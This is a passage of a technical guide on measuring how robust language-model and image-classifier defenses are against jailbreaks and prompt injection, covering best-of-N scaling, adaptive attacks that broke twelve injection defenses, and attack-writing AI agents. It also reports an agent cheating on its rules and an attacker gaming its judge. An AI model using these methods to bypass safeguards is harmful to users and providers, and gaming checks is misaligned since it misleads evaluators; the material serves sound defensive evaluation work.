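A 1% success rate on a single attempt is consistent with all three columns, so nobody can extrapolate from it to larger budgets. Even after ten attempts, A and C differ little, although an attacker with enough attempts will break every case on A and only half of the cases on C.

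For a whole test set, the formula becomes

ASR after *k* attempts = the average over cases *i* of 1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)ᵏ

The single-attempt ASR gives the average of the *p*ᵢ, but how fast the ASR grows with more attempts depends on how they are spread. For a given average, the ASR grows fastest when every case has the same *p*. When some cases are much weaker than others, the attacker succeeds on those early, and further attempts on them add nothing.

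The formula also works only if the attempts differ. With a fixed prompt and greedy decoding, a hundred attempts all give the same response. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) suggests checking for this by dividing the number of distinct responses to each request by the number of attempts. A ratio near zero would mean that the repeats tested almost nothing new. In the paper's main experiments, the median ratio was between 0.97 and 1.00.

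### Best-of-N sampling

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that repeated attempts make an attack more likely to succeed. Its method randomly changes the spelling and capitalization of a harmful request and sends new versions until one works or the budget runs out. It needs no gradients, no token probabilities and no second model to write prompts.

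The researchers tested the attack on 159 requests from HarmBench and had people review every reply that the automated judge flagged. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of the requests when each was sent once, unaltered. The attack succeeded on 41% within 100 samples and on 78% within 10,000. For GPT-4o, it succeeded on 50% within 100 samples, for $9, and on 89% within 10,000. Prompts that had worked once worked again only about 20% of the time when resent, so many of these successes depended partly on luck. The attack's random changes still mattered, because resending the unaltered request raised the success rate much more slowly.

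Hughes and colleagues found that the attack success rate (ASR) roughly followed a power law, −log(ASR) ≈ *aN*⁻ᵇ, where *N* is the number of samples and *a* and *b* vary by model. From the first 1,000 samples, they predicted the ASR of text attacks after 10,000 samples with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. The predictions were too low for the models that ended with the highest success rates.

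Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, derive a similar law from differences between cases. They assume that the *p*ᵢ follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and estimate its shape from *n* attempts per request. For a larger number of attempts *N*, this gives

ASR after *N* ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR after *n*) × (*n*/*N*)^α

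where a larger α means that the unbroken cases run out faster. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the ASR after 1,000 with an average error of 1.7 points. A simpler method, which puts each request's observed success rate into the attempts formula, was off by 12.0 points. It treats a request that survived 100 attempts as unbreakable, when its true *p* may be one in 300.

These forecasts help with planning, but they can't replace running the attempts. A Beta distribution gives every case some chance of being broken, so the forecast always approaches 100% as attempts increase and would never show that half of System C's cases are safe. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the growth follows a clean power law, and suggests that an apparent speed-up at large *N* results from small datasets. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) points out that the attempts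 in the 2024 data weren't strictly independent, because Hughes and colleagues sampled in batches of 60 and stopped at the first success.

### Attempt counts in system cards

Some developers now publish success rates at several attempt counts. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong prompt injections from the security company Gray Swan succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every case had a 4.7% chance of success on each attempt, the later figures would have been 38% and 99%. Some cases must therefore have been much harder than others, so a reader could not have worked out the 100-attempt rate from the single-attempt rate alone.

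An injection's success rate depends on the setting as well as the number of attempts. VentureBeat, citing the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, reports that a single injection succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a coding environment, the rate was still zero after 200 attempts.

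These figures are hard to compare across developers. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives a success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives an average success rate of 3.77% per attempt for GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection. Even if the attacks had been equally strong, 3.77% per attempt could correspond to a success rate anywhere from 3.77% to 44% after 15 attempts, depending on how the successes were spread over the cases.

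### When the budget changes the ranking

On Llama 3.1 8B, He and colleagues found that the search attack TAP led best-of-N by 60.5% to 43.5% after five target calls, but best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5% after 100. Feng and colleagues saw a similar reversal on GPT-4.1-mini. After one attempt, random text changes did worse than the ADV-LLM attack, but they overtook it by the fifteenth.

A buyer cares more about whether the budget changes how the target models rank. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had extra safety training. Under PAIR, the original was more robust at low computing budgets but less robust at higher ones. After ten steps, PAIR had succeeded on 98% of requests against the original and 75% against the safety-trained version. An evaluator who stopped after a step or two could have concluded that the safety training had made the model less robust.

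He and colleagues' results for best-of-N show another reversal, which they don't discuss. Within 100 calls, the attack broke 96.0% of requests on Llama 3.1 8B and 93.0% on the 70B model. But it averaged 27.4 calls per request on the 8B model and 23.0 on the 70B model, counting 100 for each request it never broke. If the 8B model had been easier to break at every budget, its average would have been lower, so the 70B model must have been easier to break at some budget below 100 calls. The gap at 100 calls is only six requests out of 200, though, and could be due to chance.

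### Should effort be capped?

Nasr and colleagues do not limit the attacker's effort because they want to know whether a defense works, not how hard it is to break. They accept that the computation an attack requires can make a defense secure, but only when it exceeds what current technology can deliver, as in cryptography.

Ehghaghi and colleagues start from a different idea in computer security, the work factor, which is the effort needed to break a system. They argue that attackers look for a return on their investment, so a defender can succeed by making attacks require more effort than they are worth.

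Several recent measures put that idea into a single number, and each loses something:

- *TRACE* divides the average effort per case by the ASR to get a cost per success. A defense that loses 10% of cases at an average of 10 queries gets the same cost, 100 queries, as one that loses 90% at an average of 90.
- *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) gives slow successes a lower score. In its experiments, even a success that used the whole budget still scores at least 0.8 out of 1, so the measure is still mostly an ordinary ASR.
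- *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates the dollars an attacker spends before finding a jailbreak that works on a set share of the requests in a domain. This reflects that an attacker can reuse a good jailbreak, but the estimate depends on how cleverly the imagined attacker screens candidates.

Ehghaghi and colleagues found that GCG needed 20 times as much computation to break half of the requests on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as on a 0.5-billion-parameter one. But their GCG runs took at most ten hours on one graphics card for 200 requests, or an average of at most three minutes per request. The twentyfold increase therefore won't deter an attacker who has downloaded an open-weight model and rented hardware for a day.

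Their runs were also very short, with at most ten steps of 128 candidate strings, or 1,280 candidates. The standard search tries 200 times as many. They report that GCG never reached 50% on any model, and weak search is probably part of the reason. At Mazeika and colleagues' estimate of 20 minutes per case for GCG, this attacker could run 72 full searches a day on a single processor. The evaluator should therefore follow Nasr and colleagues here and search until more effort stops helping, or at least use the full day.

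An attacker who uses a hosted model and risks losing their account, by contrast, can't get more calls to the target by adding hardware. If they have ten accounts and the provider closes each one after ten suspicious messages, they have 100 calls in total. At He and colleagues' averages for GPT-4o, best-of-N would use 64 calls per request, so the attacker could try one or two requests. ReNeLLM would use fewer than four, so they could try about 26.

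Account bans can therefore provide protection, but how much depends on the attack. An evaluator who tested only best-of-N would greatly overestimate that protection. An attacker can also practice on another model, so that bans limit only the final attempts on the target. *All you need to break LLMs* (2026) trained an attack model against Qwen2.5-32B and then used it on GLM-5.3-Flash, a hosted model with an undisclosed filter. The attack model succeeded on 92.5% of requests within 128 attempts each, according to the automated judge, slightly more than a version trained against GLM itself.

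OpenAI did suspend the research team's account during early experiments for that study, even though the team had been granted research access for red teaming. The suspension doesn't show how many messages a determined attacker could send, or how easily they could open another account. A company that wants credit for its bans should include them in the harness, with the detection system running and a stated number of accounts. The result then applies to the hosted product but doesn't apply to the same model if its weights leak.

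The cost view fits this attacker better than assuming unlimited effort does, provided the evaluator counts the resource that is scarce for the attacker and uses attacks designed to conserve it. For the online shop, that resource might be customer accounts. Comparing the cost of an attack with the value of one refund could understate the attacker's gain, because a message that obtains one refund may obtain hundreds.

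### Plotting the curve and deciding when to stop

A curve of ASR against budget serves both positions. People who want to know whether the defense holds can look at the right-hand end, and people who care about cost can read off the point that their attacker can afford. To produce one:

1. Take the unit and the maximum from the threat model, and choose the points to report before running anything, such as 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts per case. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) gives the same advice, since an evaluator who sees the results first can pick a flattering point.
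2. Log target calls, attacker calls, tokens, computation and human hours, including the work done before the first scored attempt.
3. For attempts that don't learn from one another, keep going after a success if the budget allows, and store every outcome.
4. Plot one curve for each attack and one for all the attacks combined, with the budget on a logarithmic axis.

Stored outcomes make the curve more accurate. If *M* attempts on a case include *s* successes, the chance that *k* of them chosen at random include at least one success is

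1 − C(*M* − *s*, *k*) / C(*M*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With two successes in 200 attempts, the estimate for 100 attempts is 75%. The formula can't go beyond the *M* attempts that the evaluator ran. It also doesn't work for a search that learns from each reply, because the order of the attempts matters. For such a search, the evaluator has to repeat the whole run.

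An evaluator can check whether the curve has flattened by comparing the ASR at half the budget with the ASR at the full budget. If the ASR is still rising, the final figure reflects where the evaluator stopped, as in Jain and colleagues' fifteen-round test. Small changes may be noise. On GPT-4o, *MT-JailBench* measured a higher ASR for the conversational attack Crescendo with a small budget (79.3%) than with a large one (74.2%), although other settings also differed.

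A curve can also flatten for reasons unrelated to the target's robustness. In He and colleagues' tests, CodeAttack's curve flattens after eight calls because the attack has only eight templates. In the best-of-N study, the curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 leveled off because the search stopped whenever the judge flagged a reply, and human reviewers later rejected some of those replies. Hughes and colleagues warn that the plateau wrongly suggests a limit to the attack.

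Sometimes an attack's success rate levels off even though a different attack could still break the target. In *All you need to break LLMs*, best-of-N had broken only 5% of requests after 512 replies from a model with the circuit-breaker defense, while the study's own attack broke 62% with the same allowance. Restarts can also help. Square Attack with restarts showed that AutoAttack had overestimated one defense's robustness. Evaluators should therefore try a different attack before they treat a plateau as the target's limit.

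For each case, the report should state whether the search ended because the attack succeeded, the attack used up its allowance, the software crashed or the provider closed the account. It should also say why the evaluators ended the whole test. A result of "12% after 200 attempts per case, still rising when the money ran out" is less impressive than "12%" alone, but more useful to readers.

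## Adapting the attack to the defense

A bigger budget helps little when the attacker spends it on an attack that the defense already stops, so a sensible attacker changes the attack. Researchers call the result an adaptive attack, but they use the term in two senses. *PIPETTE* (2026), a paper on making agents resist prompt injection, distinguishes them. A *defense-adaptive* attacker knows how the defense works and designs the attack around it. An *iterative-adaptive* attacker sends an attempt, looks at the response and revises. Many attackers do both.

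A fixed suite of attacks can't adapt to the defense, because somebody chose the attacks before seeing it. A filter that blocked exactly the prompts in the suite would have a measured attack success rate (ASR) of zero, but every other attack would work as well as before. Few developers would build such a filter on purpose, but training a model on well-known attacks and then testing it on similar ones can produce a similarly misleading result.

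### The precedent from image classifiers

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients*, examined image defenses that had looked strong mainly because their gradients didn't help attacks. They found ways to get useful gradients from these defenses, including the substitution method BPDA. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, chose defenses whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks, and broke those as well. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, count eight broken defenses for the 2018 paper and thirteen for the 2020 one.

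The thirteen defenses are more worrying because their developers had followed the advice to adapt their attacks. People who attack their own defense probably test for the weaknesses they had in mind when they designed it. A report of adaptive attacks should therefore include what the attackers changed and why they expected the change to work.

### Twelve language-model defenses

Nasr and colleagues brought this approach to language models in their re-test of 12 defenses, which they posted in October 2025 and which appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They describe all their attacks as one loop:

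1. Propose some candidate prompts.
2. Score them by running them on the defended system.
3. Select the most promising ones.
4. Update whatever writes the candidates, and repeat.

They ran the loop in four ways. The gradient version was GCG, which they used on only one defense because they consider gradient attacks on text unreliable. In the reinforcement-learning version, an attacker model is given the method section of the defense's paper and makes five attempts at a case, receiving the reply and a score after each. It repeats this 32 times per case, and training then adjusts its weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

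The search version kept a pool of past attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro read a few of them along with their results and wrote new ones, which a critic model rated from 1 to 10. Each search could use up to 800 queries. The fourth version was a public competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

The defenses fall into four families. Prompting defenses add instructions or markers that indicate which text the model should trust. Training defenses fine-tune the model on examples of attacks. Filters are separate models that inspect the main model's inputs or outputs. Secret-knowledge defenses run a hidden check and look for signs that the input has interfered with it.

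| Family | Defense | Attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | Search | 99% |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | Search | 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | Reinforcement learning | Every case |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | Search | 96% |
| Filter | Protect AI | Search | 90% |
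| Filter | PromptGuard | Search | 94% |
| Filter | Model Armor | Search | 90% |
| Filter | PIGuard | Search | 71% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | Reinforcement learning | Every case |
| Secret knowledge | MELON | Search | 95% |

The search-attack results come from 80 AgentDojo cases, and the others come from different benchmarks. The AgentDojo agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, except in the tests of MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model, and MELON, which used Llama 3.3 70B. Nasr and colleagues warn against using the numbers to rank the defenses, partly because the benchmarks differ and partly because they chose the attack they expected to work best on each defense. PIGuard has the lowest figure, but it cut the share of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%.

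Attacks on the MELON defense show what search achieves alone and what information about the defense adds. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with a harmless summarizing task in place of the user's request. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, MELON attributes the call to an injection. A search without any information about this method still succeeded 76% of the time, because it happened to find injections that worked only in the real run. When the search also had MELON's paper and code, it soon produced injections that gave different instructions for the summarizing run, and its success rate rose to 95%.

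### What the template hid

MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 70B that its developers trained to ignore injected instructions. They reported an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo. Nasr and colleagues reran AgentDojo's standard template on their 80 cases and got 5%, while their adaptive attack reached 96%. The fair comparison for the 96% is therefore 5% rather than 2%, though the gap is large either way.

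| Agent | Standard template | Search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |

MetaSecAlign's training removed six sevenths of the successful attacks when tested with the template, but only one in 25 when tested with the search. After the training, a typical successful attack took 37 queries instead of 14, but few attackers would give up over 23 more queries.

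The last two rows suggest that Spotlighting helped GPT-5 Mini quite a lot, whereas the paper's own summary is that prompting defenses offered no improvement over the undefended model. But the search ran only once per case, and its results vary a good deal between runs. Nasr and colleagues expect that several parallel runs would break GPT-5 Mini too.

*AgentDyn*, by contrast, concludes that attacks now lag behind defenses. It reports that attacks written by hand for its scenarios succeeded 2.1% of the time on GPT-5 mini, 3.0% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5.6% on GPT-5.1. Its tasks differ from AgentDojo's, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the 75% on GPT-5 mini. But the gap is very large, and the 75% came from a search with hundreds of tries and feedback on each. Weak search probably explains much of the low figure, at least for GPT-5 mini.

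Nasr and colleagues also left out defenses, such as CaMeL, in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any outside data. An injection can't add a new action to such a plan, so the attacks would have been bound to fail on most of the 80 cases. Nasr and colleagues suggest testing these defenses only on tasks where the agent has to decide what to do after reading the data. Their finding that none of the 12 defenses held therefore doesn't show that no defense holds.

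### People against the search

Search and human participants had 29 scenarios in common. The search succeeded on 69% of them, and at least one person succeeded on each.

This comparison favors the people, because hundreds of them may have tried a scenario that the search tried once. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded on 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. A single expert and a good search program may therefore be about equally strong, and a crowd much stronger than either.

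The organizers didn't tell participants which defense they faced, or whether there was one. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, so they adapted their attacks from feedback alone. Most attempts failed. Against MELON on Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning turned on, only 0.4% of submissions worked, so a company that hired one tester for an afternoon might easily have found no working attack.

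### What the harness has to expose

The seven-line harness can't run any of these attacks. An adaptive evaluation needs a practice phase first:

```python
def evaluate_adaptively(defense, build_attack, judge, practice, test, budget):
    attack = build_attack(
        source=defense.code,     # how the defense works
        query=defense.run,       # reply, actions, detector output
        goals=practice,
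        budget=budget)
    return evaluate(defense.run, attack, judge, test)
```

Here `build_attack` can be a search program, an AI agent or a person with a week to spare.

The query budget has to be large. For every combination of model and defense that Nasr and colleagues ran their search against, successful attacks took a median of at least 13 queries. A harness that stopped at ten queries would have missed at least half of these successes, even against models with no defense.

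What `query` returns matters just as much. If it returns only "succeeded" or "failed", a search can't distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt and can only guess. Against filters, the search received the filter's verdict and its confidence score. An attacker can see that score for any filter they can download, but might learn only whether a message got through a private one. The threat model should specify which feedback the attacker gets. An evaluator who mainly wants to know whether the filter works can expose the score anyway and report that the attack had access to it.

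Attacking some defenses also requires access to their internal parts. Data Sentinel prompts a detector model to repeat a secret key while reading the suspicious text, and flags the text if the model fails. The attack on Data Sentinel scored candidates partly by how likely the detector was to produce the key. A harness that returned only the final answer would not have allowed that measurement. An attacker with a copy of the defense could presumably develop the attack using their own key.

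A defense's code may be more useful to an attacker than its paper. Carlini and colleagues found that giving an AI agent the paper didn't help it break image defenses and sometimes made it do worse, perhaps because the agent got stuck before the description became relevant. They add that Tramèr and colleagues also advised human attackers to read the code, since papers describe defenses imperfectly.

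Human testers also need access to the defense. Nasr and colleagues advise developers to spend time attacking their own defense by hand, to release it in a form that others can easily query, and to give red teamers the details. For the online shop, this would mean a copy of the chatbot with invented customers, where a tester can write a support ticket, see which tools the chatbot called, and read the filter's rules and decisions.

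The code above also freezes the attack before the test. This fits an attacker who can practice beforehand but gets only one attempt at the real target. If the attacker can keep adjusting to the real target, the harness should pass `query` to the attack during the test as well. Otherwise, it will test a weaker attack than the attacker could carry out.

### Stronger attacks are harder to compare

Suppose one team breaks defense A in 60% of cases and another team breaks defense B in 30%. B may be the better defense, or its attackers may have had less time or fewer ideas. AutoAttack largely avoids this problem for images, but jailbreak research has no equivalent.

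Storing successful prompts for others to rerun doesn't solve the problem either. In *AutoRISE* (2026), an AI agent develops new attack strategies by trying them on two target models, GPT-5.4 and o4-mini. Known techniques had stalled at an attack success rate of 1 to 2% on these models, and the agent's strategies did better. But only about 29% of the successful prompts worked again on GPT-5.4, and 43% on o4-mini, because these models sample their replies at random. The strategies also had a success rate of only 8.5% on GPT-5.2, so a suite built from them would make that model look strong even though no one had adapted an attack to it.

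A better compromise is to standardize the attack procedure and let the prompts differ. *APEX* (2026), which presents a defense for agents, optimizes an attack separately against each defense it compares, using feedback from that defense, and then freezes the attack for the final measurement. GPT-5.4 writes all the attacks, and the agent under attack always runs on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Every defense therefore faces an attack made for it by an equally capable attacker. The procedure may still be poorly suited to attacking some defenses, which would then rank too high.

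Nasr and colleagues warn against treating any automated attack as a target to beat, since surviving it is necessary for robustness but not sufficient. Once an attack becomes standard, developers will tune their defenses to survive it, as they did with fixed suites. A benchmark can still use a standard attack to compare defenses, but claims about robustness should rest on the strongest known attack, as RobustBench's ranking does.

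### Automating the adaptation

Human experts are expensive, so researchers have tried to automate their work. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) does this for image classifiers with two adjustments to an ordinary gradient attack.

The first adjustment changes where the attack starts. Before each new run, the attack nudges the image to shift the classifier's scores in some direction, initially a random one. Liu and colleagues noticed that the directions that led to successful attacks followed a pattern specific to each defended model, so their attack records which directions work in its first run and favors similar ones later. The second adjustment changes how many steps the attack runs on each image. At the start of each run, it ranks the remaining images by their loss and abandons a growing share of those that seem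 furthest from a mistake, so it can run more steps on the others.

This attack found lower robust accuracy than existing methods on every one of nearly 50 defended models, with about a tenth of the steps on average. It also won a competition with 1,681 teams. But it adapts only its settings, so if a defense blocks the gradient altogether, someone still has to work out a way around it.

*All you need to break LLMs*, from June 2026, calls this more limited ability "adapting", and reserves "adaptive" for an attack that a person designs for one defense. Its method, Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO), is an adapting attack on language models that needs only the target's text. The attacker is a language model that writes a prompt by filling in blanks. It writes several prompts for a harmful request, the target answers them, and a judge scores how harmful the answers are. The method then pairs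 a prompt that scored well, *p*⁺, with one that scored badly, *p*⁻, and trains the attacker to reduce

loss = −log σ(β[log(π(*p*⁺)/π₀(*p*⁺)) − log(π(*p*⁻)/π₀(*p*⁻))])

where π is the probability that the attacker writes a given prompt, π₀ is the same probability before training, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how closely the attacker stays to its original behavior. The loss falls as the attacker becomes likelier to write the better prompt and less likely to write the worse one. The improved attacker then writes new prompts, and the cycle repeats.

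Because IHO looks only at inputs and scores, it can attack a model wrapped in filters as easily as a bare one. That helps explain its success against GLM-5.3-Flash and its undisclosed filter. But IHO needs some prompts to score better than others. If a defense answers every early attempt with the same refusal, the attacker has nothing to learn from, whereas a person who had read the defense's code might know what to try next.

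An attack that trains against a judge can also learn to fool the judge. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, a reinforcement-learning attacker did this against StruQ, raising its score by repeating a string many times. The higher score was not evidence about the defense, so they checked all their successful attacks by hand. In a human study of IHO and rival attacks, automated judges overestimated success rates by up to 213%, but human raters still found IHO more successful than the best rival.

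### AI agents that break defenses

An AI agent can read code and write programs, so it could in principle adapt the form of an attack to a defense, as a person does. *AutoAdvExBench* tests this on 75 implementations of image defenses. Of these, 51 come from research papers and 24 from a self-study course whose code is deliberately easy to follow. The agent gets the defense's code, 1,000 images and a limit on the perturbation. It succeeds if it reduces the classifier's accuracy to less than half its normal value.

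Carlini and colleagues had the agent work in four steps: run the defense, make it differentiable, try a single gradient step to check whether the gradient is useful, and extend this to a full attack. In the first version of the paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best model on the research code. It completed the first step for 31 of the 51 defenses, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11, so it failed on most of the defenses before it had attacked anything. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an early version of the TensorFlow library, because the models kept calling functions that this version didn't have.

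The conference version, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), has the latest published scores. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the research defenses by itself, and several agents together broke 37% of them and 87% of the course exercises. Agents have become much better at working with unfamiliar code since these models came out in mid-2025, so a current agent would very likely break more. Running an agent cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense in the first version, so developers have little excuse for not trying one on their own defense before publication.

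Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026), in *Claudini*, asked agents to invent better attack algorithms. An agent received the code and results of more than 30 existing gradient attacks on language models. It wrote a new attack, tested it under a fixed computing budget, read the result and tried again, about 100 times.

In one experiment, the agent attacked GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The agent developed its attacks on a single harmful request, and the researchers tested them on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best existing attack got 48% of these past the classifier, and the agent's best got 80%. In a second experiment, an agent's attack made MetaSecAlign print a chosen word in 100% of 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best existing attack after careful tuning.

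Panfilov and colleagues argue that every new defense should, at a minimum, have to survive this kind of automated research. The safeguard experiment supports them well, because the agent worked on the model it was trying to break. The MetaSecAlign result mostly shows that the standard gradient attacks had been weaker than they needed to be. The agent had developed that algorithm on three unrelated models, where its task was to make them produce random text, and had never seen the defense. The attack used MetaSecAlign's gradients when it ran, but nobody had redesigned it for MetaSecAlign.

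The agents mainly recombined and tuned published ideas, and they did much worse when they started with only GCG. Late in one run, the agent also cheated by using longer attack strings than the rules allowed, searching for favorable random seeds, and starting from its own previous best string. None of this helped on the requests it hadn't seen. A harness for such agents should therefore enforce the limits in code that the agent can't edit and make the test cases inaccessible to it. Claudini's attacks also need gradients, so this minimum can't apply to an outsider's test of a hosted product.

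### What a fixed test can still prove

A claim of robustness covers every attack in the threat model, so one successful attack refutes it, however simple. Even a fixed test can therefore refute such a claim. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) deliberately used a fixed test in *Breaking the Assumptions*. They collected 100 jailbreak prompts, mostly from public sources such as Reddit and GitHub, and sent them to six open-weight models without adapting the prompts to any defense. The prompts read like ordinary text and used role-play, hypothetical scenarios and similar devices.

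Each defense they tested relies on an assumption about what an attack looks like:

| Defense | Assumption | Mean ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 13.33% |
| SmoothLLM | Changing a few characters breaks the attack | 15.17% |
| Erase-and-Check | The attack sits at the end of the prompt | 13.16% |
| Self-Denoised Smoothing | Masking and refilling words removes the attack | 10.66% |
| Semantic Smoothing | Rewording the prompt removes the attack | 16.00% |
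| Perplexity filter | The attack is improbable text | 11.53% |

The defenses' assumptions fit GCG's fragile strings of gibberish but not a fluent story whose purpose is harmful. Erase-and-Check, for example, deletes words from the end of a prompt and checks what remains, and the attack success rate (ASR) against it was the same however much it deleted.

The audit doesn't disprove the mathematical guarantees behind some of these defenses. Erase-and-Check's theorem covers only attacks that add a string of limited length to the end of a harmful request, so it doesn't apply to the audit's prompts. The audit does refute the broader claim a buyer might read into the theorem, that the defense stops jailbreaks in general. This conclusion holds even though the prompts weren't adapted to the defense, because an attacker who knew about the defense could have used the same ones.

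The audit's claim that defenses sometimes make models less safe is less convincing. Its main example is Phi-4, whose ASR rose from 24% to 38% with SmoothLLM. But Phi-4's ASR fell to 11% with the perplexity filter, which detected no prompts in 3,000 records and so can't have changed any outcome. If the rate can move by 13 points when the defense does nothing, a 14-point rise isn't good evidence of harm.

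A fixed test reveals much less when its attacks fail than when they succeed. Without a defense, four of the six models refused all 100 prompts. Pratap and colleagues then spread harmful requests over four messages, with a monitor checking the conversation, and got harmful answers from every model. DeepSeek-R1 32B, one of the four that had refused every prompt, complied 75.7% of the time.

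## Checking a low success rate and stating what it supports

DeepSeek-R1 resisted all 100 fixed prompts, which was poor evidence of its robustness. An evaluator who gets a low attack success rate (ASR) therefore needs separate evidence that the attack could have succeeded.

### Planting an attack that must exist

The most direct check is to run the attack on a target that it ought to beat. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, alter a defended image classifier so that every test image has an adversarial example:

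1. Make many slightly changed copies of a test image, some well inside the permitted limit ε and others exactly on it.
2. Run the copies through every layer of the defended network except the last.
3. Train a new last layer to give the inner copies one label and the copies on the limit another. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Run the original attack on the new classifier, starting from the unchanged image.

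Each copy on the limit is now an adversarial example that the threat model permits. The test score is the share of images on which the attack finds one, and the pass mark is 0.95. The evaluator also makes about as many random guesses as the attack makes queries. If guessing does nearly as well as the attack, the planted examples are too easy to find.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defenses that they or others had broken. The original attacks on 11 of these defenses failed the test. One attack scored 0.04 because part of the network kept adjusting itself while the attack ran. Freezing that part and increasing the attack's steps from 20 to 75 raised the score to 1.0 and lowered the defense's robust accuracy from 60.15% to at most 1%.

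Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, random guessing found more than 75% of the planted examples. In the other, the attack pushed each image away from the classifier's predicted label instead of the correct one. When the classifier was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake. The test couldn't reveal this error because the planted classifier makes no mistakes on unchanged images.

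Failing the test doesn't prove that a defense is weak either. Zimmermann and colleagues compare a defense to a theorem and its evaluation to a proof. A reader can reject a proof because of one bad line without showing that the theorem is false. Similarly, a reviewer can question a robustness claim without breaking the defense, which makes the job much easier.

For language models, an evaluator can find working inputs by brute force. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues did this with GPT-2, an early language model, in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023). They took phrases from Wikipedia, tried up to a million token sequences in front of each, and recorded which token the model produced next. The token after "Barack" is almost always "Obama", but a few of the added sequences change it. They then picked tokens that came up about once in a million tries and tested whether two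 existing attacks could produce them. A solution existed every time, yet the stronger attack, ARCA, found one in 11.1% of cases and the other, GBDA, in 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens to work with, ARCA reached 30.6% and GBDA 9.5%.

The same two attacks had made Vicuna, a chat model with safety training, produce chosen toxic words at most 8% of the time. The planted test showed that this low rate was poor evidence of robustness. It didn't show how many of Vicuna's weaknesses the attacks had missed, because the planted task was harder than the real one, as ARCA made GPT-2 itself produce toxic words up to 84% of the time. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that better attacks would succeed on models like Vicuna, and GCG, published a month later, succeeded on Vicuna.

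A company can test whether its testers are able to find a weakness by planting one in a copy of its product. The online shop could give its testers a copy of the chatbot whose refund filter ignores one kind of wording, without telling them which. If they can't find the weakness with their normal budget, a low ASR on the real chatbot is little evidence that it is robust. The planted weakness should be about as hard to find as a real one, but the shop can only guess how hard that is.

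### Undefended systems, larger budgets and black-box attacks

Evaluators should also run the attack on the same system without its defense. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, AgentDojo's standard template never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini with no defense, so adding a useless filter could have produced a perfect score. Carlini and colleagues' 2019 guide to robustness evaluation also recommends testing a new attack on other defenses that researchers have already broken.

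Another check is to raise the budget far beyond what the threat model permits. With no limit on the perturbation, an attacker can replace a photograph of a ship with one of a deer, so a classifier's accuracy should fall to about zero. If it doesn't, the attack is faulty. For a language model, an evaluator could run a similar check by letting the attacker write the opening of the reply, then leave those runs out of the reported ASR.

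For image classifiers, a black-box attack that beats a white-box one is a warning, and RobustBench flags it automatically. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, show why it matters even for a trusted method. TRADES is a widely used form of adversarial training. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-100 several times with the same settings and different random seeds, and some runs went wrong:

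| Test | Accuracy, regular run | Accuracy, unstable run |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 53.63% | 55.93% |
| PGD with 10 steps (white-box) | 24.41% | 28.72% |
| Square Attack (black-box) | 24.26% | 12.15% |
| AutoAttack | 20.27% | 10.42% |

PGD is commonly used to pick a model during training, but a developer who used it to choose between these runs would have picked the one with half the robustness. Li and colleagues call a run unstable if Square Attack leaves accuracy at least 8 points lower than PGD does. At these settings, 7 of 10 runs were unstable. Changing only the weight that TRADES puts on robustness changed that number to 0 or 10, depending on the weight. A good result for one trained model therefore doesn't show that another model trained with the same recipe is robust, and developers should test the exact model they release.

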